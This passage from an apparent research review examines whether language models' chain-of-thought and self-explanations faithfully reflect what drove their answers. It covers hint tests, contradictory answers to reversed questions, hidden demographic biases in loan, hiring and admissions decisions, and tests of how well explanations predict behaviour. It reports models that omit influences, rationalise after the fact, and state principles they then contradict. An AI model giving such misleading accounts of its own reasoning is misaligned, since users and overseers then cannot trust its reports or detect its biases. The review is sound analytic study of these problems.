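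The direct effect is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points, and the indirect effect, which passes through the reasoning, is 35 − 10 = 25 points. Using only chains that did not mention the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found that it had an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on all three question sets.

This is good evidence that such reasoning affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning faithfully reports the hint's influence. A one-sided argument for option C will make C more likely, whatever led the model to write it. A hint can therefore change the answer by slanting the argument, without appearing in the argument the reader sees.

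The judge that looked for mentions of the hint was also weak. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If the labelled sample is typical, the false mentions and missed mentions nearly cancel out, so the overall rates may be about right even though many individual verdicts are wrong. False mentions distort the results more under repeated sampling, because a judge that wrongly reports a mention in 5% of chains without one will report at least one in 56% of sets of 16 such chains. However, Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

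A chain of thought that omits a hint can still be faithful about the other facts it used, but it is unfaithful by omission if the hint changed the answer. Simulatability tests, which ask how well an observer can predict the model's behaviour, don't rule out this kind of omission, since Zaman and Srivastava note that a chain can pass without mentioning the hint.

### The case against relying on stated reasoning

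*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* circulated as a preprint in 2025. Zaman and Srivastava, who cite that preprint, answer it in their title. The 2026 version replies to them in one sentence, accepting that hint tests may overstate the problem but saying that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful chain:

- Causal relevance: each step matters to the conclusion.
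- Causal dependence: the conclusion really depends on the reasoning.
- Completeness: the chain includes every critical cause.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows proper standards, such as logic.

They treat soundness less strictly, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. They also accept that a chain doesn't have to describe every internal computation. But a hint that changes the answer is a critical cause, so a chain that leaves it out fails the completeness requirement. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to call such a chain unfaithful or merely incomplete.

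Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied a case without hints, examining the internal activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. This explanation was clearly unfaithful, but the model gave it after answering, so the case is weaker evidence about reasoning written before an answer.

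The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful matters most when someone relies on a chain to be complete. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from excerpts. It classified 21.7% of them, and 14 of the 35 medical papers, as basing a method or safety argument on the assumption that the chain reflects the model's computation. A researcher who diagnoses a medical model's errors from its reasoning needs the chain to include the cause of the error, while a monitor looking for misconduct can benefit from a chain that reveals only some signs of it.

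Hint tests can give such a researcher only part of the assurance they need. As Barez and colleagues point out, a model that always mentions the hint may still omit other causes or include steps that had no effect.

### The same answer to opposite questions

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without inserting anything into the prompts. (Iván Arcuschin is also the first author of the loan audit.) The study asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". One answer should be yes and the other no.

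In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its stated reasoning was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and it correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, but its stated reasoning was that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%.

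Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 pairs on subjects such as film release dates, book lengths and locations, and removed pairs in which the same answer to both questions could be defended. They collected ten responses to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions with the same subject and wording, its answers leaned towards yes or no by at least five percentage points.
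- The question it did worse on had the opposite correct answer to that lean.

The last two conditions are meant to separate a systematic tendency from ordinary mistakes. The results included:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
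| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Differences in accuracy do not fully explain the differences in rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 was about as accurate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, but its rate was only 0.45%. The rate for GPT-4o-mini hardly changed when the researchers varied the randomness of its responses.

The lowest rates are less certain, since 0.04% is only two pairs. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions. A model's rate can also be lower because it declines to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this on some questions with a thinking limit of 1,024 tokens. With a limit of 64,000, it made up reasons to answer yes or no, and its rate rose slightly.

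### Whether a contradiction proves unfaithfulness

The wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls. Suppose a model recalls a film's release year as 1994 when the question mentions the film first, and as 1996 when the question mentions it second. Each chain of thought could state the year the model used and draw the conclusion that follows from it. The model's knowledge would then be unstable, but both chains would be faithful about the steps they describe.

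Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think rationalisation is more likely. They point out that models' answers lean towards yes or no across whole groups of questions, and that they could partly detect this lean in the activations before the model had written any reasoning. This is suggestive, but the wording could affect both the lean and the facts the model recalls. The flagged pairs also match the lean of their group, but this adds no support because the third condition selects only pairs that do.

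They call their measure "behavioural faithfulness" and describe it as necessary but not sufficient for a chain to match the model's internal computation. It isn't sufficient because a model could answer both questions correctly from memory and add reasoning that played no part in its answers. If the explanation based on recall is right, behavioural faithfulness isn't necessary either. Balasubramanian and colleagues make this point about a related kind of test, noting that language models often have inconsistent beliefs, which may still have faithful explanations.

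The river example is harder to explain by recall, because the facts stay the same and only the standard for comparing places changes. If distance made the comparison meaningless to the model, it should have objected to the first question too. The two prompts differ only in the order of the names, and neither chain mentions that order. The chain may accurately state the argument the model used but leave out what led the model to choose it.

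A contradiction within a single chain is stronger evidence than one between runs, which could arise because the model recalled different facts each time. Balasubramanian and colleagues found chains that build towards the right answer and then abruptly give the wrong one. In one, the model wrote that a door was closer to the foreground than a refrigerator, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer to the camera. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later uses the correct value of 13 without comment. In both cases, a reader can tell that something not stated in the chain affected the result, but not what it was.

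### Searching for influences in ordinary inputs

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin and colleagues set out to identify the missing influence. They call a factor an *unverbalised bias* if it systematically shifts a model's decisions but the model seldom cites it as a reason. "Bias" here means any such shift, fair or unfair. Their search has four steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 model proposes factors from the sample of 30 inputs, three from each of ten clusters, without seeing any of the decisions.
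2. A second language model writes two versions of each input that differ in one factor. A third checks a sample of the pairs, and the researchers drop the factor if more than a quarter of the sample contains other relevant changes.
3. The model under test decides on ordinary inputs. The researchers drop any factor that it cites in more than 30% of its responses.
4. The model decides on both versions of each input. The researchers compare the flips in each direction, and drop any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

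The comparison in the last step uses McNemar's test. Here it is on invented counts for 2,500 loan applications, chosen to give roughly the 3.7-point gap found for religion in Claude Sonnet 4:

| | Majority version approved | Majority version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Minority version approved | 1,500 | 224 |
| Minority version refused | 132 | 644 |

The 2,144 pairs with matching decisions don't help to show which religion the model favours, so the test ignores them. If religion had no effect, the 356 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like coin tosses. We would expect about 178 in each direction, with a standard deviation of √356/2, or 9.4. The larger count is 46 above that, or 4.9 standard deviations. McNemar's statistic is the square of this number:

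(224 − 132)² / (224 + 132) = 8,464 / 356 ≈ 23.8.

A value this large would occur by chance about one time in a million. Arcuschin and colleagues require strong evidence because they test many factors at once. For Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, 84 factors remained after the third step, so each needed a *p*-value below 0.05/84, or about 0.0006. They test in stages and set a stricter threshold early on, so they can stop once an effect is clear.

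### What the 30% threshold can show

Arcuschin and colleagues chose a lenient citation-rate threshold of 30%, because a threshold of zero would let a single mistaken verdict rule out a bias. The language model that checked for citations agreed with human judgements 84% of the time, and most of its errors were reports of citations that the humans did not see. They report that the exact threshold matters little, because only 8.2% of the factors that produced flips had citation rates between 20% and 40%.

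Another problem is that many flips have nothing to do with the factor. The model's responses are partly random, so even two identical applications can get different decisions. In the invented example, 132 flips go against the general trend. If chance caused all of these and an equal number in the other direction, religion made the difference in only the remaining 92, or 26% of the flips. A model whose explanations were perfectly faithful, citing religion only when it tipped the decision, would cite it in 26% of flips, and the 30% rule would still label the bias unverbalised.

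We can estimate the same share for real results, because the size of the gap and the *p*-value together imply the number of flips:

| Factor favoured | Model and task | Gap in approvals (points) | Estimated flips | Share of flips left after removing chance | Share of flips citing the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 | 355 | 26% | 12.4% |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 | 210 | 27% | 10.9% |
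| Fluent Spanish | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 | 90 | 53% | 11.8% |
| Formal writing | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 | 130 | 51% | 2.4% |
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 | 150 | 60% | 1.7% |

The estimated shares are minimums, since a factor may help some applicants and harm others. The religion result still suggests an omission, because the models cited religion in 12.4% of flips, less than half of its estimated 26% share. The evidence is much stronger for formal writing and ethnicity, which accounted for at least half of flips but which the models cited in about 2%.

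### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on loan approval, hiring and university admissions, and found 52 unverbalised biases. Some are different versions of the same bias, such as a gender signalled by a name or by a pronoun. The gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points:

| Factor favoured | Loans | Hiring | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female applicants | 5 models | 5 models | 3 models |
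| Minority race or ethnicity | 2 models | 5 models | 4 models |
| Minority religion | 1 model | – | – |
| Good English | 3 models | – | – |
| Formal writing | 2 models | – | – |
| Fluent Spanish | – | 1 model | – |

Earlier researchers had used the same résumés and found the gender and race biases by hand. The biases in the last three rows were new. In one pair of applications for a holiday loan, Gemma 3 27B refused the casually worded version and wrote that a holiday was a "significant red flag". It approved the formal version and wrote that the applicant's finances outweighed that concern. As in the religion example, both explanations mentioned the same fact but gave it different weight.

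QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, favoured résumés with fluent Spanish for a job that didn't ask for it. To see whether this was a general preference for languages, Arcuschin and colleagues tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models. Spanish had the largest effect in three of them, while French and German had little. The researchers suggest that the models respond partly to the ethnicity that Spanish implies. The evidence is weak because each test used only 200 pairs and no result survived the full correction for multiple tests. They also did not include QwQ-32B in this follow-up.

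Whether a bias stays hidden can depend on the task. Good English also raised approvals in hiring, by 21.5 points in the one model tested, but 79% of that model's responses cited it. An auditor who saw this in hiring might wrongly assume that responses in lending also cite English.

About a third of the 52 confidence intervals include zero, which seems to conflict with the significance tests. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two separate samples, which ignores the pairing. For religion, they report an interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points, while a paired calculation based on the estimated number of flips gives about 2.2 to 5.2.

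To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply 20 biases in each direction, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The search detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly dropped all 40 open ones. However, the search had already proposed these 20 factors, so the test doesn't measure how many it would fail to propose.

### Reasoning models under the two designs

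Hint tests suggest that reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers more often than other models do (59% for DeepSeek-R1, 7% for DeepSeek-V3). To test whether this holds for biases that nobody inserted, Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on loan decisions. Both come from the same base model, but only QwQ-32B received reinforcement learning for reasoning.

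| | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Factors that affected decisions | 107 | 99 |
| Dropped because the model cited them | 104 (97.2%) | 96 (97.0%) |
| Unverbalised biases | 3 | 3 |

In each model, two of the three biases favour ethnic minorities. The third favours formal writing in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and female applicants in QwQ-32B. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that reasoning training may change which biases a model has without making its reasoning more faithful. They suggest that a model can easily report a hint because it is stated explicitly, while a natural bias is embedded more deeply in what the model has learned. Balasubramanian and colleagues' results with subtle cues fit this explanation.

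The comparison is too coarse to show that the two models disclose their influences equally often. A hint test measures how often a model mentions a given influence, while the 97% is the share of influences that the model cites more than 30% of the time. If reasoning training raised the citation rate for a factor from 40% to 90%, the hint test would show a large improvement and the 97% would not change. Many of the cited factors are probably ordinary reasons for a loan decision, such as income and debt, which any model would mention. With three biases in each model on a single task, even a twofold difference could go unnoticed.

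### What the search still misses

The proposing model reads only 30 inputs, so it is unlikely to suggest a factor that appears in one application in a thousand. It is also instructed to propose broad categories, preferably with two values, which makes it less likely to propose narrow or unusual ones. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest adding factors from experts in the field, but this helps only with factors that the experts can imagine.

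The search varies one factor at a time, so it can also miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. Suppose formal writing raises approvals by eight points for younger applicants and lowers them by eight points for older ones. If the two groups are equally large, the flips in each direction cancel out, McNemar's statistic is close to zero and formal writing seems irrelevant. The loan search began with 152 factors, which form 11,476 pairs. Testing every pair would lower the significance threshold to about 0.000004 and require far more applications.

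Some factors go untested because the researchers cannot vary them alone. A longer résumé, for example, usually describes more experience. The check for unrelated changes removed 42% of the proposed factors, including 167 of 257 in hiring. The search can also miss small effects, since at its usual sample sizes it reliably detects only gaps of about four to five points or more.

In admissions, the third step removed at least 62 of the 79 remaining factors for every model because the models often cited them in ordinary responses. The search did not test whether these factors affected decisions where the models did not cite them.

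A model can mention a factor and still mislead the reader about its influence. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, had only three unverbalised biases across the three tasks, partly because it mentions applicants' backgrounds so often. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted a demographic detail and called it irrelevant. The search counts this as citing the factor and may drop it. If the detail did affect the decision, the false dismissal misleads the reader more than omitting the detail would. Balasubramanian and colleagues classify a chain as unfaithful if it mentions an influence and then dismisses it.

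## Tests of whether an explanation predicts behaviour

If an explanation describes an applicant's religion as irrelevant to a model's decision, the reader will expect the model to make the same decision about an otherwise identical applicant of another religion. A tester can check this by giving the model the second application. The same check works for any explanation that implies how the model will behave on other inputs, and the tester doesn't need to know what caused the original decision.

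*Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour using an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, the observer reads an input and its explanation and predicts the model's output on that input. In counterfactual simulation, the observer also sees the output, then predicts how the model will respond to a changed input. A weakness of forward simulation is that the explanation may give away the output.

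### Precision and generality

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used counterfactual simulation to test free-text explanations. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a mainly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to give the same answer about pork belly, but it said pork belly is not hard to find there.

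For each explanation, language models wrote several follow-up questions. Observers inferred the answer that the explanation implied, or declined to predict if it implied none. Chen and colleagues then calculated two scores:

- precision = correct predictions ÷ questions on which the observer made a prediction;
- generality = 1 − the average similarity between two of those questions.

One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the total number of distinct words across them, ignoring words such as "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of six words, so their similarity is 0.5. If these were the only questions, generality would also be 0.5.

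An explanation that implies very little would score well on precision alone, because precision ignores the questions on which observers declined to make a prediction. Generality partly corrects for this, but it only measures how varied the questions are, and questions that are all worded differently can still leave out most of what a user might ask.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the explanations' precision was between 77% and 84%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. GPT-4's explanations were about 5.5 percentage points more precise than GPT-3.5's. Chains of thought were no more precise than justifications written after the answer.

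Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was. The correlation between plausibility and precision was only 0.01, while the raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.39, so noisy ratings can't fully explain the near-zero correlation. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make them more useful for predicting its behaviour.

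### How much an explanation adds

A precision of 80% does not show how much the explanation helped, because observers might have predicted most of the answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure accuracy with and without the explanation. Their score is the *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

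If the explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.30, which in effect means the explanation removed 30% of the observer's errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means observers did better without the explanation. Unlike a hint test, this measure still works when models stop following inserted hints.

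Mayne and colleagues applied the test to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model made yes-or-no judgements on seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, and whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The test used 7,000 pairs of related inputs, 1,000 from each dataset. Five other language models, called predictors, served as the observers.

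Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models. The average NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for one of the Gemma models. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models.

The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. The NSG values below are calculated from the accuracies Mayne and colleagues report for each predictor. The two stronger predictors (last two rows) judged fewer pairs. A false change is a prediction that the answer will change when it stays the same.

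| Predictor | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | False changes without | False changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

Without an explanation, the predictors expected the answer to change too often. Mayne and colleagues credit the explanations with correcting this bias, but the correction may account for much of the gain in accuracy. With gpt-oss-20b as the predictor, explanations reduced the rate of wrongly predicted changes by 17.2 percentage points among pairs where the answer stayed the same. If such pairs made up 63% of the total, this reduction would account for the whole gain of 10.9 points. If they made up more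 than 63%, the explanations must have lowered accuracy on pairs where the answer changed.

Predicting a model's behaviour includes knowing when its answer will stay the same. But a predictor could avoid ever wrongly predicting a change by always repeating the original answer, without reading any explanation. A comparison with that rule would show how much the explanations add.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

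All five predictors were wrong for between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these cases "highly misleading". The two smallest models had the highest rates, and most of the larger ones had rates between 6% and 9%.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a self-driving car should do. Continuing straight would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". Mayne and colleagues then swapped the men and the women. The principle implies that the car should still continue straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

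Both of GPT-5.2's choices spared the women, which suggests that gender mattered and that the stated principle did not. But a single pair of choices could be due to chance, since each model answered each question only once. Mayne and colleagues checked how much randomness mattered in two models by collecting many answers to each question. A predictor that always gave the model's most common answer would reach an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 36% and 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

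The label "highly misleading" is also too strong for some of these cases. An explanation gets this label if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, whether or not any of them would have been right without it. A vague explanation of a surprising answer would count, even if it changed nobody's prediction.

Mayne and colleagues looked for features that, when changed, made such failures more likely. In the income task, these were mainly education and occupation, while changes in race, sex and age made little difference. They conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing complicated reasoning and aren't hiding social bias. The comparison is too indirect to show this, because pairs in which sex stayed the same differ in something else, often a feature that is hard to explain. A hidden effect of sex could therefore produce as many failures as those other features and so seem unimportant.

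### Whether models know themselves

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same original answer. They used the top three models from each family.

| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
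|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped predictors more than another model's did, and the 95% confidence intervals for the differences all exclude zero. But another model's explanation still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors was not specific to the model they were trying to predict.

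One case shows how the remaining difference can arise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's cited a mix of low salary, junior position, age and education. The models then gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's answer when they read its own explanation, but were wrong when they read the other model's.

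Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about its own processing that an outside observer lacks. Some of the advantage could come from reading the model's written reasoning, but the Gemma models also had an advantage, and they don't write out any reasoning before answering.

A simpler possibility is that the same general opinions shape both GPT-5.2's answers and its explanations. If it generally considers recent hires likely to leave, it would mention length of service when explaining anybody's prediction about this employee, and the explanation would fit its own behaviour best. It would have this advantage without any access to how it reached this particular answer. The outside models were also at a disadvantage because they had no record of how GPT-5.2 answered other questions.

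In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each model's behaviour. A model with privileged access should have predicted itself better than the other model could, but the two did equally well.

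This result comes from two small models and a yes-or-no prediction task, so it doesn't rule out self-knowledge in larger models that write free-text explanations. Still, it weakens the case for privileged access. The swapped explanations show that a model's own explanation contains some information specific to that model, but they don't show that the model got it by observing itself.

### The choice of related inputs

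A prediction test needs inputs related to the original one, and Mayne and colleagues identify three ways to choose them badly. Changing only one feature can miss effects that depend on a combination. Inserting random words or letting a language model rewrite the input freely can produce nonsense, such as a patient whose medical details contradict each other. If the new input is too different from the original, the test depends on the observer's knowledge of other facts. For example, a model may explain its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer needs to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

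One test takes both the original input and the new one from real records in the same dataset that differ in at most two features. This keeps the inputs realistic and makes the original explanation likely to be relevant to both. For Qwen3-32B, NSG fell steadily as the allowed number of differences rose from one to three to five, as we would expect if an explanation describes the model's behaviour only near the original input.

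The same choice keeps the test close to familiar data. Mayne and colleagues describe each heart patient with nine facts in a fixed template, so the test can't detect effects of writing style or of facts the template omits. It also misses effects that appear only when three features change together. A user's next question may differ from the last in many ways at once, or contain something no dataset recorded.

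The results varied a lot even among the seven datasets. Average NSG ranged from 43% on diabetes to 6% on the self-driving car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30% on those dilemmas, meaning its explanations made predictions about moral choices worse, which can't be seen from its overall score of 34%.

Failures on rare inputs are even easier to miss in an average. Suppose predictors' accuracy without explanations is 0.70 on all inputs, and explanations raise it to 0.798 on 99% of them but lower it to zero on the remaining 1%. Overall accuracy with explanations is 0.99 × 0.798, or 0.79, so NSG is still 0.30. In the rare group, NSG is (0 − 0.70)/0.30, or −2.33. A sample of 7,000 pairs would include about 70 from this group, but testers would notice the problem only if they knew which pairs to examine separately. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not give enough assurance when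 safety depends on the worst case.

### Correct predictions from a wrong cause

Prediction can also succeed when an explanation names the wrong cause. Suppose a loan model rejects applicants who have missed payments, regardless of their debt, but its explanations always cite high debt. If 90% of the test applicants have both high debt and missed payments, or neither, a predictor who believes the explanations will be right 90% of the time. If the same predictor would have been right 70% of the time without them, NSG is 0.20/0.30, or 67%. Despite this high score, a rejected applicant who pays off their debt because of the explanation will still be rejected.

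To separate the two causes, testers need applicants who have one problem without the other. Real records may contain few such applicants, and testers who don't suspect that missed payments are a cause have no reason to look for them. Testers may therefore need to construct cases that rarely occur, since these can be more informative than realistic inputs.

Language models used to predict a classifier's answers can score well by doing the original task themselves, so some testers replace the names of the possible answers with labels such as "Class_1". In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) wrote "explanations" that only revealed which label stood for which answer, such as "surgeon". These outscored every real explanation of the same type, although they contained nothing about how the classifier makes its decisions.

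A high NSG is evidence that an explanation helps someone predict the model on inputs like those in the test. It supports a claim about what caused the model's behaviour only if the test inputs distinguish the stated cause from other likely causes.

### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues built their test from behaviour that nobody had listed in advance. They gave a model tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. A second language model picked out unexpected behaviour and ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case, changing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

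In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently inferred the range from the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

Experiments that change a prompt and measure the effect on a model's behaviour can be used to test predictions. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools that read the activations of the model being tested: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. None of the tools improved its predictions or those of models from OpenAI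 and Google.

The tools often identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected the two. The causal link was explicit in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. This may help explain why such tools can do better on models with planted faults. Traces of narrow training can stand out because they are unrelated to the conversation, whereas an ordinary word in the prompt doesn't look unusual even when it causes the behaviour.

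The inputs are more open than those in a tabular dataset, but Karvonen and colleagues count a change as having an effect only if it moves the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moves the rate by 15 points or less. They exclude anything in between, along with behaviour that seems to have no coherent cause. Changing a sentence about religion would therefore count as having no effect on a loan decision if it moved the approval rate by 3.7 points. The test suits large, clear effects on individual prompts, but detecting a small bias across thousands of applications requires a method like the loan audit by Arcuschin and colleagues.

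### Human observers

People may not use explanations as language models do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 participants to test heat maps from six feature attribution methods. After screening, about 240 people remained in each of three experiments:

- Huskies and wolves: the classifier relied on the background, such as snow, instead of the animal.
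- Leaves: the classifier separated two plant families that untrained people find hard to tell apart.
- Foxes: the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers on seven new images. Some saw heat maps while they studied, but nobody saw them during the test, so the maps couldn't reveal the answers. Another group saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the classifier, in case any map made people pay more attention.

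The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds, calculated from the results for each round:

| Images | No map | Unrelated map | Best attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (Saliency) |

Heat maps helped people discover that the classifier relied on the background and learn what it looked for in leaves. None of the six methods gave a significant benefit on the fox images. The best method also varied by task. Saliency, which shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, was among the best for leaves but one of the worst for huskies and wolves.

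Colin and colleagues then found that scores on a standard deletion test did not predict which methods would help people. Some of the methods with the best scores helped least. The evidence for a negative relationship is weak because the comparison covered only six methods. The result also does not show that faithfulness is unimportant, since deletion tests measure it imperfectly.

Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows *where* in an image the classifier detects something but not *what* it detects. Learning that it relies on a fox's ears doesn't help much if the relevant difference is their shape. This idea is supported by the finding that when the maps were less useful, the highlighted areas looked more alike across the two classes. It is plausible, but they developed it after seeing the results and tested it on the same three sets of images.

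*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested free-text explanations on 28 people. Participants read a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance if the predictions were independent.

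The type of follow-up question affected the accuracy of people's predictions more than the explanation did. Without explanations, people predicted correctly 82% of the time when the follow-up changed a word such as "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption behind the original question. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up, but they could also mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

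Language models in the same study seemed to benefit much more from explanations. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, averaged over all the explanations and follow-up questions. Some of the gain may have come from the models answering more often, because they could decline to predict. On one type of yes-or-no question, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without an explanation, which is worse than chance. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

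## Plain-language explanations and checks against the model

A heat map or a table of feature scores means little to someone who doesn't understand the method that produced it. A language model can run such methods and explain their results in ordinary sentences that answer a user's question. But it can also add reasons without evidence, and someone who was refused a loan can't tell these from the supported ones by reading the answer.

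### Conversations about a model

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) reduced this risk in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* by using a language model only to interpret the question. Suppose a user asks how a model's diabetes predictions for patients over 30 would change if their body mass index were ten points higher. The language model translates the question into a command in a small programming language. TalkToModel runs the command on the diabetes model and puts the results into a prewritten sentence. In this example, the share of patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

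The language model can still turn a question into the wrong command. The best version produced exactly the right command for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset. When the command is wrong, the user gets a true answer to a different question, but the prewritten sentences restate which patients and which change they describe, so the user may notice the error.

When a user asks for the most important features, TalkToModel computes attributions with SHAP and with four settings of LIME, then shows the one that does best on a test similar to the deletion test. The test makes small random changes to the top-ranked features and measures how much the output changes. It ignores whether a feature's score is positive or negative, so an attribution that presented every reason for approval as a reason for refusal would do just as well.

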